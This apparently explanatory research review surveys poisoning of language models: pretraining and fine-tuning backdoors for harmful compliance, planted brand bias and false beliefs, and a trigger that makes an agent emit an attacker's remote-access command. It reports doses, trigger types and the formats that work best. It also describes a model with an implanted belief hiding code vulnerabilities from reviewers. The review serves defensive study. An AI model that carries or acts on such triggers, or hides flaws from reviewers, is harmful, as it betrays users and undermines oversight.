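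A backdoor can fade even if the later training contains no harmful requests. In one experiment with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model already trained as an assistant, Souly and colleagues put all the poison at the start of fine-tuning and continued with harmless instructions. After 100,000 of these, the backdoor's success rate was close to zero. However, Hubinger and colleagues found in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) that backdoors fine-tuned into more capable models survived safety training.

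However, overwriting can't be the whole explanation. If safety training had completely replaced the planted behavior, the model would have responded to a request containing the trigger with an ordinary refusal, not a broken answer.

Samples that Zhang and colleagues took before post-training give the second explanation some support. When asked for a way to get cocaine through airport security, the 7-billion-parameter model replied with chatty nonsense. Safety training could not have caused this because it had not happened yet. At the same stage, models poisoned to copy text or prefer a brand did so almost perfectly. The cocaine reply is only one sample, though, and the unpoisoned model's fluent refusal shows that a model of this size could write normal sentences after post-training.

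If weakness were the cause, larger models should come closer to success, but Zhang and colleagues saw no clear pattern with size. This is weak evidence against the explanation, because their models differed too little in ability to show much of a trend. The average benchmark score rose from 47% at 604 million parameters to 51% at 7 billion.

There may be another reason for the failure, which neither study tested. A model that has not yet learned to refuse can predict a harmful answer from the request alone, so the trigger does little to improve its prediction. Gibberish is predictable only from the trigger. The poisoned number lists of Clarke and colleagues had a similar weakness, and worked only once clean lists provided a contrast. The poison for harmful compliance may also have needed matching examples in which the assistant refused the same kind of request without the trigger. This could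 explain only part of the failure, because the trigger did change the answers, so the models must have learned something about it.

The style of the poison may have mattered too. Hu and colleagues also tried sample chats as poison for their command backdoor. In the 4-billion-parameter model with the file-path trigger, Pass@32 after all post-training was 3.2% with chats, against 92.7% with prose that stated the rule. The same model could learn the command from prose, so the poor result with chats was not due to a lack of capability. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean conversations easily overwrite a response pattern but not a stated belief.

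Poisoning with chats can work. Zhang and colleagues also used chats to install gibberish output and prompt copying, and both behaviors lasted. But harmful compliance conflicts with safety training more directly than either of those behaviors does. Hu and colleagues did not test harmful compliance, and it isn't obvious that prose would work as well for it. A document can state that a model answers certain requests, but the model still needs the knowledge and skill to answer them.

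Both original explanations are probably partly right. The models learned to respond to the trigger with something other than a normal reply, could not produce a coherent harmful answer, and then went through training that pushed them toward refusal. To separate the causes, someone would have to poison the pretraining of a much more capable model and test it after each stage of post-training. The failure of this one attack, in models trained on 5% of the usual data, is weak evidence that the behavior cannot be installed.

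### Poisoning a model that can already answer

Fine-tuning avoids the problem of weak models, because researchers can start with a capable assistant. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5 Turbo on a mix of harmless instructions, harmful requests with refusals, and harmful requests with the trigger and a harmful answer. The mix had one refusal for every poisoned example. They varied the number of poisoned examples and increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They ran each setting five times and had another model judge whether the answers complied.

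The poison count decided the result in both models, while a hundredfold increase in clean data made little difference. For Llama, the researchers fitted the formula

$$\text{ASR} = 0.86 \cdot n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples and $\beta$ the number of poison samples. The table shows what the formula gives.

| Poison samples | 1,000 training examples | 10,000 | 100,000 |
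|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 11% | 7% |
| 20 | 61% | 55% | 49% |
| 30 | 80% | 78% | 76% |
| 50 | 86% | 86% | 85% |

Clean data weakens the attack when there are very few poison samples. With 10 samples, the success rate in the largest dataset is about a third of the rate in the smallest. With 30, the difference almost disappears. To reach 80% success, an attacker needs about 30 samples among 1,000 examples and about 34 among 100,000, so the required poison rate falls from 3% to 0.034%. As with the formula for language switching, other equations would fit the data about as well as the one used here. This equation also caps the success rate at 86%, but one Llama model with 100 poison samples complied with 96% of triggered requests.

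That model refused every harmful request without the trigger, and 93% of those with a similar but wrong trigger. It also refused 39% of harmless questions that sounded harmful, up from 6% for the original model. Fine-tuning without poison raised this rate to 29%, so most of the increase came from the fine-tuning itself. GPT-3.5 Turbo needed more poison samples than Llama. Souly and colleagues cannot say why, because OpenAI has not published the details of its fine-tuning service.

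These results are strong evidence that a small, nearly constant number of samples can install harmful compliance during fine-tuning. They are much weaker evidence about pretraining. Llama already understood the requests, knew enough to answer them and had learned to refuse them, so the poison only had to teach an exception, whereas a model early in pretraining has not yet learned to refuse. The matching refusals in the training set also made it clear that the exception depended on the trigger.

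The order of training matters just as much. Souly and colleagues tested their models immediately after fine-tuning, usually with the poison spread evenly through the data. When they moved all the poison to the beginning, the attack mostly failed because the clean examples that followed removed it. Poison from pretraining faces a similar problem, since all of post-training follows it. Placing the poison at the end worked with 100 or more samples when the learning rate stayed constant, but not when it declined during the run. An insider who can write to the fine-tuning data therefore has a much better chance of installing this backdoor than an outsider who can only publish on the web, though any later clean training could still remove it.

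Applying this result to pretraining is risky. For a dataset of a billion examples, the formula predicts 80% success with only 38 poison samples, but 100 documents, each much longer than a typical chat reply, failed to install even gibberish output in pretraining.

### Releasing an ability with one word

A fine-tuning experiment suggests why so few samples are enough in a capable model. In *The 'Sure' Trap*, Tan, Huang and Li (2025) planted a compliance backdoor without any harmful answers in the training data. Their poison examples paired harmful requests containing a trigger with a single word of agreement. They added an equal number of refusals for harmful requests without the trigger and filled the rest of the dataset with harmless instructions.

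With about 50 poison examples, two Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters gave the agreeing word to nearly every new harmful request that contained the trigger, then wrote a harmful answer in 60 to 80% of cases. Without the trigger, the smaller model gave unsafe answers less than 15% of the time. The threshold was about the same for datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples. Since the poison contained no harmful answers, it only got the models past the refusal, and they must have drawn the content of their answers from what they already knew.

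Agreement learned from harmless prompts carried over to harmful requests, but much less strongly than when the training data included harmful requests. When Tan and colleagues used only harmless prompts, the agreeing word became reliable only after about 150 poison examples. The smaller Llama model then gave unsafe answers to roughly 20% of triggered harmful requests, compared with about 5% without the trigger.

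GPT-3.5 Turbo, by contrast, almost always gave the agreeing word and then stopped, so its rate of harmful answers stayed near zero. Tan and colleagues think that its stronger safety training separates agreeing from answering. A simpler possibility is that GPT-3.5 Turbo learned the poison examples more exactly, since the replies in those examples also end after one word. When Souly and colleagues trained the same model on poison examples with full harmful answers, it learned to write such answers, so its safety training does not block every compliance backdoor.

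## Biased recommendations and false beliefs

A planted bias, unlike a backdoor, needs no trigger. If pretraining poison makes a model prefer one brand of printer, that preference can sway anyone who asks the model about printers, without the attacker having to reach them. This would be more useful to an advertiser or a propagandist than making the model output gibberish or copy its prompt.

Without a trigger, however, ordinary documents also affect the behavior the poison targets. Almost no ordinary document contains a typical trigger, so the model learns what should follow it only from the poison documents. A model learns about printers, by contrast, from the many reviews, manuals and forum posts already in the corpus as well as from the poison. The 250 documents that installed a gibberish backdoor are therefore a poor guide to how many it would take to change a model's preference between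 two printers.

Poison of this kind is also hard to remove because it consists of ordinary prose. When Graf and colleagues had a model rewrite pages containing planted claims, most of the claims survived. Rewriting also preserved 70% of planted harmful answers but only 7% of the triggers tied to them, so it usually broke the backdoor. Claims planted without a trigger don't have this weakness. Quality filters help little either, because they score how a text is written, not whether it is true. In one simulation, a chatty comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia passed easily.

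### Fifty products and fifty facts

Zhang and colleagues tested whether poisoning pretraining data could bias models without a trigger, using the same five model sizes as in their backdoor experiments. They chose 50 pairs of competing products, such as HP and Epson printers, and 50 factual comparisons, such as whether Mont Blanc or Mount Everest is taller. For each pair, GPT-4o generated 50 questions, each with two answers, one favoring each side. The researchers put 40 of the questions into the pretraining data as chats in which the assistant took the attacker's side, and kept the other 10 for testing. They picked the favored product at random, but for factual comparisons they always favored the wrong answer.

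The poison again made up 0.1% of 100 billion tokens. If it was split equally among the 100 pairs, each pair received a million tokens, more than twice the amount that made models output gibberish in Souly and colleagues' experiments. With only 40 short chats per pair, each chat must have appeared in training hundreds of times.

The researchers tested the models after post-training and counted a success when the model gave the attacker's prepared answer a higher probability than the alternative. The poisoned models favored the attacker's answer in more pairs than the unpoisoned models did, for both products and facts. The size of the increase was not clearly related to model size.

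This score is a poor measure of the advice a user would receive. Suppose a model assigns a probability of two in a billion to "HP makes more reliable printers than Epson" and one in a billion to the reverse. The attack counts as a success, even if the model would almost always write that both brands are reliable. A slight preference also counts as much as a firm one. Every test question names both products, whereas someone who asks for a good home printer usually names neither and might get a recommendation for a third brand.

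Two published samples show that the bias can reach freely written text. After post-training, a 7-billion-parameter model said that Texas is slightly smaller than California and invented areas for both states. Before post-training, a model of the same size recommended HP over Epson for high-volume printing and gave reasons. Two samples don't show how often this happens, and Zhang and colleagues did not measure what share of the model's own recommendations had changed, which an attacker trying to sell printers would need to know.

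### Planted claims about well-known brands

Graf and colleagues repeated the product experiment on a smaller scale. They pretrained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters from scratch, on about 40 tokens per parameter. The poison in each poisoned model's training data favored Citroen over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. They wrote 60 short questions and answers for each pair by hand, used 40 as poison and tested on the other 20. In their main experiment, the poison was short chats between a user and an assistant, which a filter could easily catch. They also tried two plainer formats that look more like web comments. They set the poison rate at 0.1%, 0.01% or 0.001%, and measured how often the model assigned a higher probability to the favored answer than to the same answer with the names swapped. Unpoisoned models scored between 51% and 57%.

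Before any post-training, poison at the highest rate raised the score by about 19 to 21 percentage points at every model size. At the lowest rate, the increase rose from 3 points in the smallest model to 11 in the largest, which had trained on 20 times as much poison, so the rate alone does not determine the effect. The pattern is clearer when the rates are converted into tokens, and the table pairs small and large models trained on similar amounts of poison.

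| Poison tokens | Parameters | Training tokens | Increase after pretraining, in points | Increase after fine-tuning, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 260,000 | 65 million | 2.6 billion | 9.5 | 5.5 |
| 284,000 | 709 million | 28 billion | 11.1 | 1.5 |
| 600,000 | 150 million | 6 billion | 16.0 | 5.3 |
| 520,000 | 1.3 billion | 52 billion | 11.2 | 2.3 |
| 2.6 million | 65 million | 2.6 billion | 18.6 | 7.4 |
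| 2.8 million | 709 million | 28 billion | 17.6 | 2.7 |
| 6.0 million | 150 million | 6 billion | 20.1 | 5.6 |
| 5.2 million | 1.3 billion | 52 billion | 18.7 | 3.3 |

In most of these comparisons, about ten times as much clean text made little difference to the increase after pretraining, but in the second, the larger model shifted less. Graf and colleagues did not design the experiment to test for a fixed count. Model size also changed along with the amount of clean text, so a larger model's faster learning could have offset some of the dilution. Still, the amount of poison predicts these results much better than the poisoning rate does.

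The effect also levels off. No model scored above 74%, even with 52 million tokens of poison about a single pair. At roughly 50 tokens per text, each of the 40 planted texts would have appeared about 26,000 times. The models may have mostly memorized these texts and learned only a modest general preference. If so, more varied poison might have had a stronger effect.

Instruction training then removed most of the bias. Graf and colleagues fine-tuned every model on clean conversations and safety examples, without preference training or reinforcement learning. At the highest poison rate, the smallest model kept about 40% of its shift, and the two largest kept less than 15%. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the remaining increase was 2 to 3 points at poison rates of both 0.001% and 0.1%. Each score is based on only 60 test questions, so an increase that small could be due to chance.

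This is hard to reconcile with the lasting bias that Zhang and colleagues found, because their models had 604 million to 7 billion parameters and also went through preference training. A larger dose cannot explain the difference, because at the highest rate, Graf and colleagues' largest model was trained on about 50 times as much poison per pair. The two teams post-trained their models on different conversations, and some datasets may overwrite a preference more thoroughly than others. Zhang and colleagues also copied the chat formats of real assistants, while Graf and colleagues used plain labels. The realistic formats may have helped the bias last, as they perhaps did for gibberish. Format made some difference in Graf and colleagues' own tests. Before fine-tuning, poison without question and answer labels worked about as well as the other formats. After fine-tuning, its effect fell to zero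 in the two largest models, while poison with the labels "Q" and "A" kept an effect of 2 to 3 points.

An outsider would also struggle to plant enough comments. The 520,000 poison tokens that shifted the largest model by 11 points amount to about 10,000 short comments. If 0.13% of attempts survive crawling and filtering, the attacker would have to comment on about eight million pages, and fine-tuning mostly erased the shift. Better writing is unlikely to help much. When Graf and colleagues had GPT-4.1 revise comments over several rounds, telling it which ones had passed the filters, survival did not rise significantly. Genuine comments survived only slightly more often than planted ones, which suggests that the page around a comment matters more than the comment itself.

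Attackers can poison a smaller share of pretraining data through Wikipedia than they once could. Zhang and colleagues calculated that an attacker could poison up to 0.27% of OLMo's training data through Wikipedia edits alone, because Wikipedia made up 4.3% of that data. Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the corpus Graf and colleagues used. If 6.5% of articles are open to attack, as Carlini and colleagues estimated, an attacker could poison about 0.004% of Dolma 3's documents this way.

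### Implanting a fact by fine-tuning

The clearest evidence that documents can make a model accept a false claim comes from fine-tuning, in AI safety research. In *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) wanted to give models false beliefs, for instance to replace dangerous knowledge with harmless errors. They had a language model write news articles, textbook passages and other documents that all assumed a chosen claim. Then they trained a finished assistant to predict the text of these documents, as in pretraining. This method is called synthetic document fine-tuning.

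Wang and colleagues usually trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on 40,000 documents about a single false claim. They grouped the claims by how strongly each conflicted with the model's existing knowledge. Some concerned events after the end of its original training data, such as the budget for an AI infrastructure project. Others contradicted known events. One of these said that twelve countries were bidding to host the 2034 World Cup, although Saudi Arabia was the only bidder. The most extreme claims, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law, contradicted basic knowledge.

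The models accepted a wide range of claims but resisted the most absurd ones. In the hardest test, they had to choose between the true and false versions side by side, and belief in the false version fell steadily as the claims became less plausible. One model used the false inverse cube law to solve a physics problem, then picked the correct law when it saw both. Whether a model "believes" something can therefore depend on how someone asks. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?*, which repeats some of these experiments, calls measurement the core problem, because models have a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than crisp beliefs that a researcher could look up.

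A claim can affect what a model does even when the model rejects it on reflection. Wang and colleagues implanted the idea that human reviewers always ignore code below a certain kind of comment, then instructed the model to hide vulnerabilities in the code it wrote. The model sometimes added such comments, although it almost always recognized the claim as false when it was also shown the true version. Simply stating the claim in the instructions had the same effect, so this behavior was easy to induce. Still, a planted claim might be useful to an attacker even if the model rejects it under careful questioning.

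### How deeply models hold the implanted beliefs

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested whether such models merely repeat a claim or rely on it as they would on real knowledge. They implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open assistant model with 70 billion parameters. For each claim they used 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They sorted the claims into four classes:

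| Class | Example | What the false claim contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| After the training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | nothing the model has read |
| Before the training data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | reports of one event |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | technical knowledge |
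| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | basic science or history |

The beliefs affected far more than answers to direct questions. A model that had learned that cakes should be baked at 450°F instead of 350°F used the wrong temperature when asked to write oven software. Models also applied implanted claims in rough estimates several steps removed from the subject. All but the egregious claims reliably affected the models' behavior in practical tasks.

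Most of the beliefs also persisted when challenged. Telling a model that it had just learned something false, and that it should reason from first principles, reduced belief only slightly. When another model pointed out contradictions in a four-turn debate, the fine-tuned models often argued back with details from the planted documents. Longer reasoning did not consistently weaken belief in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before it answers. In one case, the model recalled that 350°F was the usual advice and still chose 450°F.

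These models are far behind the best of 2026, and Slocum and colleagues say it is unclear how the method will work on much more capable systems. Wang and colleagues found that belief in egregious claims stayed about the same across three Claude models of increasing ability. This gives no sign that more capable models resist better, but the three models cover a narrow range. Wang and colleagues also note that an agent that regularly meets outside information might gradually correct a false belief.

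Tying the belief to something in the prompt seems to make it weaker. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* reports a 2026 experiment that trained models on documents with the relevant false fact stated in the prompt. The models believed the fact more strongly than prompting alone could achieve, but abandoned it when repeatedly challenged. Models trained on 10,000 documents about one fact, without the fact stated in the prompt, were better at maintaining the belief when challenged.

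Slocum and colleagues also tested the models with probes, simple classifiers meant to separate true statements from false ones using the model's internal activity. In a smaller Llama model, probes trained to find implanted falsehoods caught most of them, but missed every claim about events after the end of the training data and three of the five about earlier events. A developer using probes to find planted claims would therefore probably miss the most believable ones.

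In training runs with 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents, belief usually appeared between 2,000 and 10,000, or one to five million tokens. With 10,000 documents, models showed high belief in the more plausible claims when asked directly, while belief in egregious claims kept rising with more documents. One to five million tokens is about 2 to 12 times the dose that installed gibberish output in pretraining. The comparison is loose because these were finished models that already knew many of the right answers, and the tests required much more than a switch to random text.

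Repeating the same documents can partly substitute for adding new ones. When Slocum and colleagues used fewer distinct documents for the same length of training, models believed plausible claims about as strongly, but implausible ones less. For one implausible claim, belief fell from 80% to 50% when they used 2,000 distinct documents instead of 40,000. More varied documents hardly changed the answers to direct questions, but made the models much better at applying the claim elsewhere. Replacing well-known people and institutions with invented ones, or removing them, made no difference, so in this setting at least, the models did not give more weight to claims from apparently reliable sources.

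Models fine-tuned on documents about a single claim brought the subject up in answers to distantly related questions, which could reveal an attack. Mixing in ordinary web pages reduced these mentions but did not eliminate them. Poison in a full pretraining corpus would be a far smaller share of the text, so it would probably cause fewer of these mentions, but the experiment did not test that.

In all of these experiments, the researchers trained finished assistants on the documents, then tested the assistants without further clean training. The results are therefore limited evidence about pretraining, as fine-tuning results usually are. An insider who could add documents late in training would come closer to these conditions than an outsider posting on the web.

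### Effects on other subjects, and medicine

A planted opinion may also affect a model's answers on other topics. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* trained models on liberal or conservative conversations and found that the shift weakened on questions further from the original topics but still affected a test of gender bias. In *What happens when you train models on false facts*, a 3-billion-parameter model adjusted related beliefs in the expected direction but also changed unrelated ones. An 8-billion-parameter model changed fewer unrelated beliefs but did not always adjust the related ones strongly. Both studies used fine-tuning. If this difference between model sizes also holds in pretraining, a false claim planted in a larger model might change fewer unrelated beliefs, which would leave testers fewer errors to notice.

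False beliefs about medicine are a concern because a wrong answer can injure someone. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* describes an experiment that inserted false biomedical facts into a model and checked the results on 1,025 of them. The model repeated the errors but performed as well as before on other biomedical tasks, so a general test of medical skill would not have exposed them. However, the attackers edited 1.1% of the model's weights directly instead of planting documents, so the result doesn't show how much poisoned data such an attack would need. Direct editing may also produce a different kind of belief than poisoning does. When Slocum and colleagues tried another method of direct editing, models often learned one consequence of a claim without the rest.

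Graf and colleagues' vaccine comparison comes closer to poisoning because they planted the claims in pretraining. But preferring one vaccine maker to another is much milder than stating a false dose or recommending a dangerous treatment. They also report results only as an average across the three brand pairs.

### When a fixed number of documents could be enough

A simplified calculation shows why competition might matter. Suppose a corpus contains $b$ poison documents that give one answer to a question and $h$ honest documents that give the opposite answer. If nothing else in the documents tells the two groups apart, a model predicts the text best by giving the poison answer a probability of

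$$\frac{b}{b+h}$$

If no honest document contains the trigger, $h$ is zero and the fraction is 1 regardless of corpus size. The attacker only needs enough documents for the model to learn the link, which is consistent with the fixed number of documents needed for gibberish. For a claim about a subject that other people write about, the attacker also has to compete with the $h$ honest documents. If $h$ grows with the corpus, the number of poisoned documents has to grow too.

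If 50 honest documents say that a rival is better than an obscure industrial pump, the formula gives the attacker's answer a probability of 83% once 250 poison documents are added. A larger crawl may find few new pages about the pump, so the same 250 documents could still be enough. In a public controversy with five million honest documents split evenly between two sides, adding 250 to one side moves the probability from 50% to 50.0025%. No user would notice that change, but a score that only records which answer is more likely could count it as a success.

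These numbers are invented, and the comparison between the pump and the controversy is an inference. Some measurements support that inference indirectly. Slocum and colleagues found that the probability a model gave a false claim before fine-tuning accounted for about 60% of the variation in how well fine-tuning implanted the claim. A low starting probability probably reflects, in part, how much contrary text was in the model's earlier training data. The researchers also cite earlier work suggesting that how often each of two conflicting claims appears partly determines which one a model adopts. False claims about recent events, which the earlier training data didn't cover, were the hardest to tell apart from real knowledge. Those claims had an advantage, though, because the true events were surprising and the false versions often seemed more likely even before fine-tuning.

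The results for brands don't fit the formula so well. Before fine-tuning, similar amounts of poison usually shifted the models by similar amounts, even though people write constantly about Boeing and Airbus and a corpus ten times larger should contain far more about both. One explanation is that few of those pages say which company is better, and those that do may disagree, so little in the corpus consistently contradicts the poison. If so, the poison's effect depends on how many documents answer the attacker's particular question, and a famous company could be an easy target on a narrow question. The larger models may also have learned more from each poison document, which would partly hide the effect of competing documents.

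Post-training probably widens the gap between obscure and contested subjects. Developers have good reason to write examples of balanced answers to well-known political questions, but not to questions about industrial pumps. Graf and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that languages with little text online could be easier to poison, since an attacker could supply a larger share of everything written on a subject.

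It is therefore plausible that a fixed number of poisoned documents can install a narrow claim that few honest documents address, but unlikely that it can broadly change a model's opinion on a subject that millions discuss. The measurements so far don't cover either case directly. The pretraining experiments used familiar products and well-known facts and scored prepared answers, and their results differ on how much bias survives post-training. None varied the number of honest documents while holding the poison and the model fixed, which would show how much those documents counteract the poison.

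## Harmful commands run by an agent

A slanted answer does harm only if a person acts on it, but the software around an agent automatically runs the commands it writes, often with all the permissions of the user who started it. Hu and colleagues asked whether poisoning only the pretraining text could make such an agent issue a command chosen by the attacker. Their October 2026 study appears to be the first to follow a harmful action from pretraining to a finished agent.

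The payload was a single fixed command that gives an attacker control of the user's machine. This is hardly more difficult for the model to learn than a fixed string of text, since it only has to reproduce the command at the right moment. But the command is far more useful to the attacker because it can serve many aims. Someone who controls a machine can copy its files one week and delete them the next without poisoning anything again.

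### Building and testing the agents

Hu and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters from scratch, using the designs of Qwen3, a family of open models. In the main experiment, each model trained on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb, a public collection of filtered web pages, and poison made up 0.1% of the text. They trained each size on every combination of two triggers and two kinds of poison document, with three random seeds, for a total of 36 poisoned models. They assumed an attacker who can get documents into the corpus at random positions but doesn't know the model's design, its post-training or the software that will run it.

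Nearly half of the clean fine-tuning examples taught command-line work, and the rest covered general instructions and safety. During reinforcement learning, the model wrote one command per task and an automatic check scored it.

The finished agents were fairly weak. On 300 test tasks, the 4-billion-parameter models with the more effective kind of poison gave the exact reference command 11.5% of the time and began the command with the right word 67.2% of the time. The unpoisoned model scored 11.9% and 64.6%. Exact matching understates ability, because a task often has several correct commands, but the scores were close enough that a developer who tested only ability would have noticed nothing wrong.

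To measure the backdoor, the researchers used about 1,000 prompts for each trigger, sampled 32 answers to each prompt and searched the answers for the attacker's command. They did not run the commands. Another model judged a sample of them and rated 98.5% as working for one trigger and 93.7% for the other.

### From pretraining to the finished agent

The table gives Pass@32 after each stage, averaged over three runs, for poison documents that state the rule in ordinary prose. The last two columns are for the finished agents.

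| Trigger and parameters | Pretraining | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Lowest and highest run | Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File path, 600 million | 8.0% | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% | 0.5–30.6% | 0.7% |
| File path, 1.7 billion | 2.9% | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% | 24.4–83.5% | 10.9% |
| File path, 4 billion | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% | 87.9–96.7% | 50.9% |
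| Rare string, 600 million | 0.4% | 3.1% | 3.9% | 2.1% | 0.0–3.6% | 0.1% |
| Rare string, 1.7 billion | 1.1% | 6.8% | 6.9% | 4.0% | 0.3–9.4% | 0.4% |
| Rare string, 4 billion | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% | 3.8–20.0% | 1.8% |

Clean fine-tuning made the backdoor stronger in every row. Hu and colleagues explain that a pretrained model has not yet learned the chat format of the test prompts, so it rarely answers with any command. Once fine-tuning teaches the format, the backdoor becomes visible. Testing before post-training is therefore unreliable. The three 4-billion-parameter runs with the file path scored between 1.3% and 85.0% before post-training, and all three ended above 87%.

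Preference training and reinforcement learning had much less effect on this behavior. One likely reason is that running the attacker's command didn't affect how well the model did on its training tasks, so the training did little to strengthen or remove the behavior.

Zhang (2026), in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, used poisoned fine-tuning to teach Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5 to call a tool that the attacker controls. After fine-tuning, the attack worked at most 0.2% of the time. After clean reinforcement learning, it worked 40 to 98% of the time on inputs like those in training, and 13 to 30% on held-out ones. The tool could always return correct answers, so calling it earned a higher reward than the model's own attempts. Clean training can therefore strengthen a backdoor that almost never works at first, if the payload increases reward. An insider who knows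 which tasks a developer will reward could exploit this more easily than an outsider.

Larger models were more vulnerable. With the file path, the results for the three sizes barely overlap. With the rare string, the averages also rise with size, but runs of the same size vary so much that the evidence for a trend is weaker. Hu and colleagues suspect that larger models better retain a rarely seen association through post-training, and they expect the largest commercial models to be at least as vulnerable. The largest model they tested had 4 billion parameters, and all sizes trained on the same amount of text, so the experiments did not test whether the poison persists when larger models train on more clean data.

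### What 32 attempts can hide

Pass@32 is lower than the Pass@k formula predicts because the successes are concentrated on certain prompts. Dividing Pass@1 by Pass@32 gives the average share of answers that contained the command, counting only prompts where it appeared at least once. For the 4-billion-parameter agent with the rare string, that share was 17%, or about 5 of the 32 answers. The command never appeared on the other nine tenths of prompts. With the file path, the same model produced the command on nearly every prompt, and in 55% of the answers to those prompts. The 600-million-parameter model had a higher Pass@32 with the file path (13.1%) than the largest model had with the rare string, but on prompts where it produced the command, it did so in fewer than 2 of the 32 answers on average.

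This affects how to read the researchers' argument that a deployed agent gives the attacker many chances. Those chances would mostly come from different tasks, whereas Pass@32 repeats one task 32 times. Repetition helps little if the task is one that never produces the command. In the best of the three rare-string runs, Pass@1 was 3.96% and Pass@32 was 20.0%. If that agent instead met the trigger once in each of 32 unrelated tasks, the chance of at least one success would be

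$$1 - (1 - 0.0396)^{32} \approx 73\%$$

This assumes that real tasks resemble the test prompts, which is doubtful. Still, although Pass@32 is much higher than the rate at which the agent misbehaves, it may understate the danger from an attacker who needs only one success across many users.

### Natural and injected triggers

The rare string was a run of characters that almost never appears in ordinary text, so an attacker has to put it somewhere the agent will read, such as a web page. Its position in the prompt hardly mattered. When the researchers inserted the string at a random point in the task instead of in a block of added context, Pass@32 for the largest model was 12.5%.

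The other trigger was any file path containing a particular company's name. People who work on that company's machines might type such paths every day, so the attacker would not have to deliver anything after the poisoning. The trigger also limits the attack to people who use those paths, which gives an attacker who wants access to one organization good reason to prefer it. An insider might know exactly which names and paths to expect there.

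Pass@32 was almost nine times as high with the natural trigger (a file path) as with the injected one (a rare string), but the two tests used different kinds of request. Hu and colleagues tested the rare string on everyday jobs such as checking logs or listing files. They excluded requests to download or install something, because those might have acted as triggers on their own. They tested the file path on requests to set up a system, where the attacker's command looks like a much more natural reply. Some of the difference may therefore come from the tasks, and a fair comparison would use the same requests for both triggers.

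The evidence that the backdoor responds only to the natural trigger is also incomplete. No poisoned agent produced the command on the 300 ordinary test tasks. When the researchers removed the rare string from the prompt, models with the rare-string backdoor produced the command in at most 0.06% of answers. The researchers report no matching test of the file-path trigger, in which the same set-up requests would mention another company's files. The results therefore don't show how much the backdoor depends on the company's name and how much on a set-up request that contains a path.

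The models learned more than a list of paths. After fine-tuning, the largest ones scored 92.2% on paths that appeared in the poison documents and 92.0% on paths that didn't. But all of these paths contained the company's name, so a link between the name and the command would be enough to explain the result.

A natural trigger also has a drawback for the attacker, because people can set it off by accident. Because Pass@1 is 50.9%, someone at the target company who read the agent's commands would probably see the payload within a few requests. A payload triggered by a rare string stays hidden until the attacker uses that string.

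### Stating the rule or showing it

Both kinds of poison document taught the same rule. A demonstration is a sample chat in which the user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the command. A declaration mentions the rule as a fact in an ordinary piece of writing. Hu and colleagues based the declarations on synthetic document fine-tuning, which Wang and colleagues had used to implant false beliefs.

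Declarations worked far better than demonstrations with either trigger. In the largest finished agents, declarations reached a Pass@32 of 92.7% with the file path and 10.5% with the rare string, compared with 3.2% and 0.0% for demonstrations. With the file path, the relative difference was even larger in Pass@1, at 50.9% for declarations and 0.1% for demonstrations. Demonstrations had almost no effect in the smaller models, where their Pass@32 never exceeded 0.3% at the end of training.

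Declarations are harder for developers to filter out of their data than chat transcripts. Chat transcripts are conspicuous in a web corpus, but declarations have no common format that a filter can search for.

According to Hu and colleagues, demonstrations teach the model only a habit, which clean chats easily overwrite, while declarations teach it a belief that a certain situation calls for a certain command. Clean chats teach the model how to use tools but don't contradict that belief, so the model still acts on it in a chat format that no poison document used.

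The explanation is plausible, but the measurements don't establish it. The models trained on demonstrations scored close to zero even before post-training, so there is no sign that they had a strong habit for the clean chats to overwrite. But the tests used the developer's chat format and the poison chats deliberately used others, so the models may have learned the habit only for the formats in which they saw it. The declarations also came in 50 styles, compared with 20 for the demonstrations. Slocum and colleagues found that more varied documents made models better at applying an implanted claim in new settings, so variety might account for some of the gap.

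One test would be to prompt the models in the poison's own chat formats before and after clean fine-tuning. If the models reliably produce the command before but not after, training on clean chats overwrote the behavior. If they still produce it after, the behavior survived but stayed tied to those formats. If they never produce it, they never learned it. Another experiment could separate the effect of wording from that of format by putting stated rules into chats and demonstrations of the behavior into prose, with the same variety of styles in each.

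To test whether the finished agent holds a belief, researchers could ask it in plain questions what should happen in the triggering situation, and see whether it can state the rule and draw conclusions from it. They could also train it on documents that contradict the rule. If the model holds a belief, those documents should weaken the backdoor more than the same amount of unrelated clean chat does. If it has only linked a company's name with a string of text, it might produce the command but be unable to answer questions about it sensibly.

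Knowing whether a poisoned model has learned a belief or only memorized a link between two strings would be useful beyond this attack. A memorized link gives an attacker only the behavior that the documents describe, whereas a belief might guide actions that no document describes.

### Smaller doses and growing corpora

A poisoning rate of 0.1% requires about 500,000 documents of roughly 200 tokens each, or 100 million tokens in total. At the survival rates that Graf and colleagues estimated for web comments, an outsider would have to post on about 380 million pages. An insider could add the documents directly, although that much new text might attract attention.

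The researchers therefore also tried smaller doses, using the 4-billion-parameter model, declarations and the rare string. Each result comes from a single run.

| Poison rate | Documents | Pass@32 after all training | Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 500,000 | 20.0% | 3.96% |
| 0.01% | 50,000 | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| 0.0005% | 2,500 | 1.4% | 0.07% |

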